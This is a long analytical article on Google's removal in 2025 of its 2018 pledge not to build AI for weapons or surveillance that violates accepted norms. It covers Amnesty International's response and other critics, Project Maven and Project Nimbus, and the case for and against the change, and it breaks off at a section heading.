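# Amnesty International's condemnation of Google for dropping its AI weapons and surveillance pledge

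## What did Google promise in 2018, and what did it remove in 2025?

In June 2018 Google published the AI Principles, a set of rules for its own work on artificial intelligence. They listed four kinds of AI application that the company pledged not to design or deploy, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. The pledge arose from a dispute between Google and its employees over a military contract. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Two days later the human rights organisation Amnesty International called the decision shameful, asked Google to reverse it and asked governments to pass binding laws.

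### Project Maven and the staff protest

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. According to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, then deputy defense secretary Bob Work started it in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software labels objects in the footage, such as buildings, so that analysts can find them faster.

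Google signed up for 18 months of work on Maven in September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). It worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and could veto any press release. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in internal emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a member of the defence sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. The emails also link Maven to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Google therefore had much more than $9 million at stake when its employees began to object.

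In March 2018, Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's contract to work on Maven, a Pentagon AI project. A Google spokesperson replied that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter asked Google to leave Maven and announce a policy never to "build warfare technology". The letter later passed 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees resigned.

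On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, which met the letter's first demand. The Intercept reported the same day that Google had not committed to refusing other military contracts involving AI. Google released its policy six days later, but it was narrower than the one the letter had demanded.

### The text of the 2018 pledge

Google issued the AI Principles on 7 June 2018 in a blog post by Pichai, who called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. Seven general objectives come first (AI should "be socially beneficial", "be accountable to people" and so on). Then, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", come four items:

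1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing injury to people or directly facilitating it.
3. Tools for collecting or using information in surveillance, if that surveillance breaches "internationally accepted norms".
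4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights.

The pledge's scope depends heavily on its qualifiers. The second item clearly rules out a missile guidance system and clearly allows payroll software in an army office, but Maven falls somewhere in between. Its software labelled objects in video, which injures nobody, though the Pentagon wanted the labels partly to find targets. Whether that "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions may come between the label and the strike, and the post doesn't specify how many. Arguably, the pledge would have allowed Maven, even though Google wrote it because of that project.

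The surveillance item has a similar gap. It excludes only surveillance that violates accepted norms, but states disagree a great deal about what those norms are, and the post names no treaty, court or standard for deciding. A government wanting to buy a monitoring system could say, perhaps sincerely, that the system was lawful at home and normal abroad.

The first item is hardly a prohibition, since it lets Google proceed if the benefits are much larger than the risks. A similar weighing of benefits against risks is what remained after the 2025 rewrite.

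Pichai also wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging a possible use, the company would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. The post included no outside check on compliance and no penalty for breaking the pledge. In a later edition of its *AI Principles*, Google added under the four items that the list "may evolve".

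Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague on the day Google published it, in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, found it unclear whether the principles could stop Google from taking on another programme like Maven, but also reported that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the pledge. The Campaign is a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

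### How far the pledge bound Google

The best evidence that the pledge had some force is Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract. Google gave two reasons in a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. The first was that it could not be sure the work would align with its AI Principles, and the second was that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Fortune (2018) reported a third, commercial reason, which was that Google had wanted the Pentagon to split the contract among several companies, but the Pentagon planned to choose a single winner. Google had grounds to withdraw without the certifications, so the episode cannot show that the principles alone made it leave.

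Google's exit from Maven shows more about how it read its own rules. In March 2019 Kent Walker, the senior vice president for global affairs, wrote to staff that another technology company would take over the work. According to The Intercept (2019), that company would run some of it on "off-the-shelf" Google cloud computing, meaning rented processing power without Google's AI services. Walker described the handover as consistent with the AI Principles, and Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. On this reading, the pledge stopped Google from building image recognition for the drone programme but still allowed it to rent computers to whoever built it next.

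Google reported in 2022 that it ran ethics reviews and had enlarged Responsible Innovation, the central team that applied its AI principles to products, before moving it into the company's compliance office. Outsiders could see little of what those reviews decided. Human Rights Watch (2025) thought it unclear how far Google had followed its principles, but pointed out that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. An objection based on the company's published policy is harder to dismiss than a purely personal one.

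### Project Nimbus

Employees cited the principles most persistently against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) explains in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies.

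Google says Nimbus is ordinary commercial computing for government ministries, which accept its standard terms of service, and that the contract is not directed at sensitive or classified military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Pichai called Nimbus a request for proposals from the finance ministry. KQED compared that remark with the Israeli government's description of the project, which lists the defence ministry and the army among the partners. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that both are Nimbus customers.

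The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) also disputes the claim about standard terms, drawing on a 63-page overview published by the Israeli government. According to the overview, "adjusted" terms of service written for this contract replace the companies' usual ones, and the government may make "any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. Israel's finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell what they forbid. In December 2020, before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that the company would have to accept non-negotiable terms and that Israel could change the contract unilaterally. When an employee asked Walker in October 2024 how Google made sure that Nimbus complied with the AI Principles, he pointed to the company's acceptable use policy and terms of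 service. Asked about the adjusted terms, a Google spokesperson said that the company had been "very clear" about which terms govern the contract and that nothing had changed.

Before the Project Nimbus deal, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that customers such as Israel's defence ministry might use Google's cloud in ways that helped to violate human rights, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. They gave Israel's conduct in the West Bank as an example. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report showing that Google also knew before signing that it could not control what Israel and its military did with the technology.

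Google's ties to the Israeli military grew closer after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Dwoskin and Kaff (2025), in *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military after Hamas attack*, used internal documents to show that Google employees worked from the first weeks of the war to give the military access to the company's newest AI. One employee warned that the military would go to Amazon if Google refused, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sold AI technology to IDF following Gaza war outbreak*. TIME described a contract under which Google would spend a year advising the Israeli defence ministry on its "landing zone", a secured entrance to Google's cloud for the ministry's own use.

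It is hard to say from the wording whether any of this broke the pledge. The second item covered technologies whose principal purpose was to cause injury, which is not the principal purpose of a cloud platform, even when an army rents it. The surveillance and human rights items more closely match the concerns that Google's own advisers put in writing. But applying those items requires knowing what the customer does with the service, and Google had signed a contract that made this hard for it to find out.

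A more direct accusation became public in February 2026, when The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) reported a former employee's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The former employee alleged that Google broke its own policies in 2024 by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone video. According to The Jerusalem Post, the alleged help began with a customer support request from an Israeli army email address. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Faces Ethics Controversy Over Gemini Support for Israeli Defense Contractor* reports that the sender wanted better recognition of drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers, and that Google denies the allegation. If the complaint is accurate, Google helped with much the same task that its employees had protested against in 2018,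 and did so while the pledge was still in force.

### The change of 4 February 2025

An Internet Archive copy cited in TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance* shows that the four items were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. They were gone by 4 February, when Bloomberg and The Washington Post both reported the deletion. Later accounts disagree about which outlet noticed it first. Quartz credits the Post, while Zeff (2025), in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, credits Bloomberg.

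Google announced the new version in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They presented the update in the context of global competition for leadership in AI. The post describes the new principles but doesn't mention what Google removed. A spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance and referred them to the post, according to their article *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* reported that Pichai's 2018 text stayed online, with a note at the top directing readers to the new page.

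The 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table shows the 2018 and 2025 wording side by side.

| Subject | AI Principles of 2018 | AI Principles of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not build them, nor other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is injury | No mention |
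| Surveillance | Google will not build technology for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No mention; a general promise of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of either | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with user goals, social responsibility", and the same widely accepted principles |
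| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The last two rows have barely changed. In 2018 Google was already promising human control and weighing benefits against risks, but until 2025 it also ruled out some projects whatever their benefits. Suppose an air force asks Google to build software that picks out people for a missile to hit. Under the old text, a reviewer first had to ask whether this was a weapon, or something whose principal purpose was injury. It was, so the review ended there. Under the new text, the reviewer goes straight to weighing benefits against risks, and the software may go ahead if Google judges that the benefit to national security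 is large enough.

Outsiders can also check a fixed ban more easily than a judgment about benefits and risks. If Google has published a rule against building weapons, anyone who learns that it is building one can point to the rule. To dispute a judgment that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, a critic needs to know which benefits Google counted and how likely it thought the harms were, and the 2025 text does not commit Google to publishing either. But a fixed ban can be crude, since it would exclude a system that identifies targets more accurately and so kills fewer bystanders. Google deliberately chose a fixed ban for weapons in 2018, even though the same document weighed benefits against risks for almost everything else.

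Google's principles still mention international law and human rights, but no longer as grounds for refusing to build a technology. In 2018 Google said it would not build technology whose purpose contravened human rights principles. In 2025 it said its procedures should "align with" both the user's goals and those principles, without saying in that sentence what happens when the user is an army whose goals conflict with them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That goes a little too far. Due diligence is a weaker duty than refusal, but it still means investigating possible harms before a sale, and Google's announcement does say that its work will stay consistent with international law.

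The deletion made the most difference to custom weapons work, which the old wording covered most clearly. It made less difference to general-purpose models, which are AI systems built for many uses rather than for one customer. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes an April 2026 agreement that makes Gemini, Google's main general-purpose model, available to the Pentagon on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Even under the pledge, a lawyer could have defended the sale of such a model with the argument used for cloud computing in 2019. Google kept the distinction between custom and general-purpose work in its 2025 announcement, which said the company would consider whether a job needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on technology that is already widely available.

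The same announcement cites specific prohibitions that remain in Google's product policies and terms of use. These are quite strict for ordinary cloud customers, and in 2024 they banned any use that could cause death or serious harm. Under Nimbus, the Israeli government had replaced them with its own terms.

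## What did Amnesty International say, and how well does its argument hold?

On 6 February 2025, Amnesty International published *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), a press release of four short paragraphs and a background note. Its argument comes from Matt Mahmoudi, Amnesty's researcher and adviser on AI and human rights. Mahmoudi accused Google of setting a "dangerous precedent" after "years of recognizing" that its AI should not contribute to human rights violations. He warned that AI could now fuel surveillance and killing "at a vast scale", and said Google was free to sell mass surveillance technology, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", and target generation software. He concluded that Google should restore its commitment and that states should pass binding rules.

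Mahmoudi named only one right, privacy. The right to life is also at stake, and the background note adds freedom of expression and thought, non-discrimination and the right to protest.

"Precedent" is a slightly odd word for what Google did, because other companies had acted first. During 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their usage rules to let American defence and intelligence agencies use their models, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. The charge makes more sense if it refers to how Google withdrew its promise, by quietly deleting a list it had published for more than six years.

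Mahmoudi's only reference to the pledge's history is the phrase "years of recognizing". The press release mentions neither Project Maven nor the staff protest. Journalists connected these to the pledge, including Kelleher in 2018 and Fortune (2026), which compared the Maven protest with the one over the 2026 Pentagon agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, instead linked the 2025 change to Project Nimbus. Leaving Maven out makes Google look more principled than it was. Google wrote the pledge under pressure from thousands of employees, so it may have dropped the pledge because that pressure had weakened, not because it had changed its mind about the danger. That would strengthen Amnesty's case for a law, since it would mean the rule lasted only as long as the pressure behind it.

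### Mass surveillance technology

The background note cites Amnesty's research on Google's business. Amnesty's *Surveillance Giants* (2019) describes how Google and Facebook offer free services, collect data about anyone who uses them or visits other websites that carry their trackers, and use algorithms to turn the data into profiles. Advertisers pay to reach people with particular profiles, though the companies do not sell the data itself. Advertising supplied 84% of Google's revenue at the time. Amnesty argued that tracking on this scale can never be a necessary or proportionate intrusion into private life, and that users do not freely consent to it when they can't get the services any other way.

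This is a legal argument based on company filings, court rulings and earlier scholarship, and Amnesty spoke to senior Google staff before publishing it. It mostly concerns advertising, so it has little about what Google might sell to a police force. The 2018 pledge was in force when Amnesty found Google's main business incompatible with the right to privacy. This is awkward for Amnesty, because by its own account the pledge had not protected that right.

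Amnesty has also studied facial recognition, which is closer to the product Mahmoudi had in mind. For its *Inside the NYPD’s Surveillance Machine*, more than 7,000 volunteers examined every road intersection in New York City and found over 25,500 cameras. Researchers compared the locations with census data and with records of stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Areas with more stop-and-frisk incidents were more exposed to cameras that could feed facial recognition software. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of cameras rose with the share of non-white residents. Police cameras covered roughly the whole of one sample route to a 2020 protest in Washington Square Park.

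The police had refused to release their records, so the study measured where they could have used facial recognition rather than where they did. Its coverage estimate also assumed high-resolution cameras that can capture a face at about 120 metres. The link it found with race might partly reflect factors it did not separate out, such as how busy the streets are.

Amnesty International (2025) published better evidence in November, nine months after its statement on Google. The evidence came from more than 2,700 records that a court ordered the police to release in 2022, after the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, sued on Amnesty's behalf. Police had run facial recognition on two men at a New Year's Eve event after someone reported that they were not dancing and that one had yelled into his phone in "a Middle Eastern language". They had also used it to identify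 two singers because of the content of their music video. The police department had stopped tracking the software's accuracy in 2015, after finding its error rate too high.

These cases show police identifying people who had given no sign of committing a crime. Amnesty picked the cases to support a campaign for a ban, so they can't show how common such uses are. Amnesty's evidence is also about what police do with such technology, whoever supplies it. Microsoft, not Google, developed the system New York's police use to watch their camera feeds.

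### Semi-automated signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on people chosen because their behaviour fits a pattern, when the attacker doesn't know who they are. Mahmoudi did not explain the "semi-automated" version. Presumably software would look for the pattern in drone footage and a person would approve the attack.

Amnesty International's *Will I be next?* (2013) examines nine of the 45 American drone strikes reported in North Waziristan, a region of Pakistan on the Afghan border, between January 2012 and August 2013. Researchers carried out more than 60 interviews, used local teams that worked independently of one another, and checked testimony against photographs, video and satellite images.

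Their main objection to signature strikes was legal. In an armed conflict, the law presumes a person is a civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, and an attack based on a pattern of behaviour may in effect reverse that presumption. Such patterns were also a poor guide in North Waziristan. "Over here every man carries a gun", one resident told Amnesty, so an operator watching from above could easily mistake a villager for a Taliban fighter.

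The worst attack in the report was on 6 July 2012 in the village of Zowi Sidgi. Missiles hit a tent where labourers had gathered after work and killed at least eight people. A few minutes later, more missiles hit the people who had come to help. Witnesses and relatives counted 18 dead and at least 22 injured, and insisted that none of the dead were fighters. Amnesty thought this might have been a signature strike but couldn't confirm it, because the United States released no information about the attack. The village lay on a route that Taliban fighters used. The American government said that, in general, its strikes were accurate and most of the dead belonged to armed groups.

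These strikes took place years before Project Maven began, so they are not evidence of whether AI makes the method worse. AI could make it worse, because software can search far more footage than analysts can and flag every group that fits the pattern. It could also make it better, if it learned to recognise a group of miners having dinner. Amnesty's legal objection would apply in both cases, because matching a pattern, however accurately, does not establish that a particular person is taking part in the fighting.

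### Target generation software

Target generation is the use of software to produce lists of people or places for a military to attack. Mahmoudi named no examples, but the best known are Israeli. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined several of the Israeli military's tools, using officials' statements, press reports, interviews and data the military had published online, apparently by mistake. One tool, Lavender, scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Another, The Gospel, lists buildings to attack.

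Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. It works roughly like this:

1. The military labels the people it already suspects of belonging to an armed group.
2. The software looks for features that these people share. A book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests what they might be, such as being in a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones.
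3. It searches the rest of the population for the same features and gives each person a score.
4. Officers decide how high a score must be before a person can become a target.

The software starts with no confirmed examples of civilians, and some of the features it uses are common among innocent people. For example, civilians who flee a bombardment also change phones and addresses.

Even a fairly accurate system can produce a bad list when most of the people it scores are civilians. Suppose that 20,000 of a million adults are fighters, and that the software flags 90% of the fighters and only 2% of everyone else. It would list 18,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians. (These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the Israeli military knows Lavender's real error rates.)

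Much therefore depends on how carefully people review the software's list. The Israeli military denies that its database is a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, call the software "very preliminary" and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review its recommendations. Careful review would remove many of the civilians in the example above. But Mahmoudi complained that developers design such software "to speed up the decision to kill", and speed makes careful review harder. Human Rights Watch also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, says that AI could improve targeting but finds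 that its use in Gaza has been "more about speed than accuracy".

How much harm the tools have done is unknown. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

Amnesty raised a similar worry in March 2026, after an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 100 children. *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* (2026) uses satellite images to show that walls had separated the school from a neighbouring military compound since at least 2016. Amnesty suspected that American planners had relied on outdated intelligence and argued that AI would magnify the risk of such failures, but it did not claim that AI had caused this one. Outdated records can mislead both human planners and software, but software can turn many more of them into targets before anyone checks them.

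### Testing the argument

Put as a series of steps, Mahmoudi's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Google's principles used to rule out all three products.
2. Now that the list is gone, Google may sell them.
3. States that buy them could violate human rights on a large scale.
4. Google dropped its rule when it suited the company, so voluntary rules are not enough.

Mahmoudi drew both demands from these steps.

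Amnesty's headline refers to a "Ban on AI for Weapons and Surveillance", which overstates the surveillance part of Google's 2018 pledge. The pledge covered only surveillance that violated accepted norms. Amnesty thinks that police use of facial recognition for identification always violates human rights, but many police forces disagree, and Google could have sold the software to one of them without clearly breaking its word. Target generation is a stronger case for Amnesty, because software built to list people for attack does seem to "directly facilitate injury". Google's best defence would have been the Israeli one, that officers make the real decision later. But outside the list of pledges, the same 2018 post also said that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", with no qualifier about principal purpose, so "ban" is a reasonable word for the weapons part.

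The deletion also doesn't show that Google has sold any of these products. Mahmoudi cited no contract or customer and claimed only that the decision "enables" such sales, which is correct. Many readers will have understood him to mean that Google dropped the rule in order to make the sales. That reading has some support in the announcement, where Google wrote of AI that "supports national security", and in the 2026 Pentagon agreement. But the agreement covers a general-purpose model, and outsiders can't see whether the Pentagon uses it for anything on Mahmoudi's list.

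Amnesty's background note has a more serious omission. It quotes the deleted promise about international law and human rights without mentioning that Google's *Our AI Principles* still refers to both, so Google could fairly reply that it never abandoned human rights. Human Rights Watch reported both the dropped pledges and the new wording on the same day.

A fixed ban is easier for outsiders to check than a general commitment, as EFF's use of Google's old list shows. In a September 2024 letter to Google's head of human rights about surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, EFF (2024) cited the list's surveillance item and asked whether Google denied reports that Israeli officials saw its cloud technology as critical to their surveillance operations. Most of EFF's other questions relied on the UN Guiding Principles, the 2011 UN standard on companies' responsibility to respect human rights, so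 general commitments are also of some use to critics. But those questions were mostly about procedure, such as what due diligence Google had done and which experts it had consulted, and a company can answer them by describing its procedures. That kind of answer is harder to give when a company is asked whether it did something it had promised not to do.

The former employee who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission also relied on the list. The complaint alleges that Google misled investors by breaking published policies that it had included in federal filings. Google replied that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Washington Post pointed out that one of Google's video services tracks objects free for 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 buys about 22 hours of footage,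 which seems enough to be meaningful. The complaint may fail, but a similar one would be much harder to bring if Google had only promised to weigh benefits and risks.

Specific rules can also lead a company to act against a customer. Microsoft's terms of service bar mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Microsoft's cloud held phone-call data from large-scale surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some services. This only partly supports Google's old list, because Microsoft's rule was in its terms with customers, which bind them in a way that a page of principles does not, and Microsoft acted only after the Guardian report. Google's Nimbus contract forbids such a cut-off, so restoring the 2018 list would not by itself let Google do the same.

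### The two demands

Mahmoudi called self-regulation a "facade" immediately after asking Google to go back to it. His demands for a restored pledge and for legislation are compatible if the pledge is a stopgap, since Google could restore it in a day and legislation takes years. A restored pledge would help critics and employees in the meantime, but Google could delete it again just as easily.

Amnesty also asked for more than the old pledge. Mahmoudi wanted Google to refrain from developing or selling systems that "could enable serious human rights violations". The weapons item in the 2018 pledge was about a technology's principal purpose, but this demand covers any serious violation a system might enable. Cloud storage and translation tools could both enable such violations, so taken literally, the demand would stop Google from selling almost anything to a government. A workable version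 would need to specify how likely the violations must be, and Google would then have to estimate risks, much as it does under the 2025 principles.

The demand for binding law avoids some of these problems. Mahmoudi asked for rules on the deployment of these technologies, which could bind Google's competitors and the armies and police forces that use them. If Google alone refused a sale, the customer could go elsewhere, as a Google employee warned about Amazon. But the governments that would have to pass these laws are also the customers. Amnesty wrote in 2019 that the prospect of access to companies' data discouraged governments from regulating corporate surveillance. Governments may be even more reluctant to restrict weapons they want to buy.

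## Who else objected, and what is the case for Google's decision?

Amnesty was one of several organisations that criticised Google in the first week of February 2025. Some current and former employees objected too, and three US senators wrote to the company later that month. Most of them shared Amnesty's worry about weapons and surveillance, but they asked for different things.

### What the other critics added

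Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* argues that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for "enforceable law", because a company can suddenly drop its own prohibitions. Anna Bacciarelli, senior AI researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the decision "unilateral" in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. That is fair, since Google wrote the pledge itself and needed nobody's consent to delete it. Human Rights Watch also predicted a "race to the bottom", though other companies had joined that race before Google.

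Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that had welcomed the pledge in 2018, thought Google's decision and similar moves by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 made companies more likely to build systems like those Israel had used in Gaza. It asked political leaders for international law on AI in weapons. It also recalled the staff protest over Project Maven and offered to support employees who resisted the new policy.

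The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, also traced the pledge to Maven. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) points out that Google dropped the pledge shortly after President Trump overturned President Biden's executive order on safe AI. The United States therefore lost a government safeguard and a voluntary one within a few weeks.

EFF tied the decision to Project Nimbus and argued that governments were spending so much on defence and surveillance technology that Google did not want to miss out. But it also wrote that the contracts would bring only a "few extra bucks" to a company worth $2.3 trillion, which makes profit a less obvious motive. Profit makes more sense as a motive if Google expected the market to grow quickly, as its sales staff had expected with Maven.

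The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights looked at which laws already applied. The European Union's AI Act bans most live facial recognition in public places and sets strict conditions for several other police uses, but it exempts military uses. Armies must still obey the laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians. The center doubted that current AI could reliably meet those standards. In Europe, the loss of the pledge probably matters more for weapons than for police surveillance, which the AI Act already partly restricts.

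Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch mostly wanted information. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they asked Pichai whether Google was already developing or using anything that could count as a weapon. They also asked whether it would consult workers and affected communities before doing work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

Google employees reacted on Memegen, an internal message board. *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025) describes one post that showed Pichai searching for "how to become weapons contractor?" and another that asked "Are we the baddies?" These were among the most popular posts of the day, but only a handful of Google's more than 180,000 employees wrote them, and some of the others may well have supported the change. In 2018, thousands of employees had signed a protest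 letter. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that Google evidently felt able to make the change without a significant backlash.

Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, said Google would "probably" now work on technology that can kill people directly (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

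### Errors about the old pledge

Some critics misdescribed what Google had deleted. Human Rights Watch wrote that the old principles excluded AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, and EFF listed "surveillance" with no qualifier. Both left out the condition about internationally accepted norms.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights erred in the other direction. It treated weapons as one example of technology whose purpose contravenes human rights, which would have left Google free to build any lawful weapon. The pledge listed weapons as a separate item, which covered lawful ones too. Stop Killer Robots wrote that protesters helped to end Project Maven, but they ended only Google's part in it.

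Other accounts exaggerated the old ban. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) says the deleted section "prohibited military use", but Google had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in many areas. The senators quoted all four items correctly.

### Where the critics agreed and disagreed

Support for new law was common but not universal. The table shows what each organisation asked for in its February 2025 statement.

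| Organisation | Restore the pledge? | New law? | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Yes | Yes | None |
| Human Rights Watch | Not requested | Yes | None |
| Stop Killer Robots | Not requested | Yes, internationally | Resistance by tech workers |
| EPIC | Yes | Yes, with stronger oversight | None |
| EFF | Yes | Not requested | Users should decide whether Google deserves their business |
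| NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights | Not requested | Not requested | Google should justify the change and detail its safeguards |

Worker action has the best record of these, because it got Google out of Maven and produced the pledge. But it depends on employees staying willing to protest. Consumer choice looks weaker, because people who use Google's search engine have no say in what the company sells to armies, and a boycott would have to be very large before advertisers noticed.

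### The UN Guiding Principles

Human Rights Watch was the only one of these organisations to cite the UN Guiding Principles in February 2025, although EFF had used them in its 2024 letter to Google. John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, developed the principles over six years, according to the guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011.

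The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) covers states' duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' need for access to a remedy. The principles apply to every company, whatever its size, sector or location, so Google had a responsibility to respect human rights both before it wrote the pledge and after it deleted it. But the principles create no new obligations in international law, so nobody can take Google to court simply for falling short of them.

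The principles recommend that governments use a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. Amnesty's demands for a restored pledge and binding law fit that advice well. Under the principles, states should also use their own purchases to promote respect for human rights, for instance through contract terms. This can work badly when the customer is the state whose conduct is in question, as in Project Nimbus, where Israel wrote terms that limited the suppliers' control.

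Google's home government could step in but does not have to. The drafters noted that international human rights law did not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, or forbid them from doing so.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

In Google's announcement, executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis began their case by describing how much AI had changed since 2018, from a niche research topic to a technology "as pervasive as mobile phones" on which countless organisations build their own applications. They did not explain why this made the old list of banned applications unsuitable, but the reasoning is probably that such a list suits products with a single use. A model like Gemini can draft a school newsletter or summarise intercepted messages, and Google cannot know during training which of these a customer will want.

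Hassabis also told Axios that there were now "tons of models", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and that much of the technology was "commoditized". If an army can download a similar model from someone else, Google prevents very little by refusing to sell one.

This is a reasonable argument for selling general-purpose models to armies, but Google hardly needed to delete the pledge to do that. Google had also promised in 2018 to consider whether a technology was unique or widely available. The deletion mattered most for custom weapons, and the availability of chatbots has little bearing on whether Google should build those.

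Hassabis discussed custom work in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He said that Google planned to concentrate on things it was "uniquely suited to", such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and argued that helping with these was a moral duty. He may be right about the duty, but neither example required a change of policy. In its 2018 post, Google named cybersecurity as work it would continue to do with governments, and defence against biological attacks was never likely to count as weapons work.

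Perrigo also asked whether Hassabis had compromised. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had secured a promise that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. He denied it and said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental thing had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh risks, an account that leaves out the fixed ban on weapons.

### Shared standards

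Manyika and Hassabis also argued that Google no longer had to rely so heavily on its own rules. Google cited AI frameworks from the G7 group of large economies, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. It now bases its annual responsibility report on a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Common standards have an advantage over a company's private list because outsiders can use them to compare companies and no single company can rewrite them.

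But they mostly help organisations manage risk and do not settle which weapons a company should refuse to build. Even a piece that supported Google's decision, *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, acknowledges that "no widely accepted global framework" governs AI in combat. Some democracies are partly responsible for this. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, European ministers and campaigners said the United States, Britain and Israel were among the few countries opposing binding rules on AI-powered weapons, Computer Weekly reported. So Google gave up a specific rule on weapons where shared standards are weakest.

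### Democracies and national security

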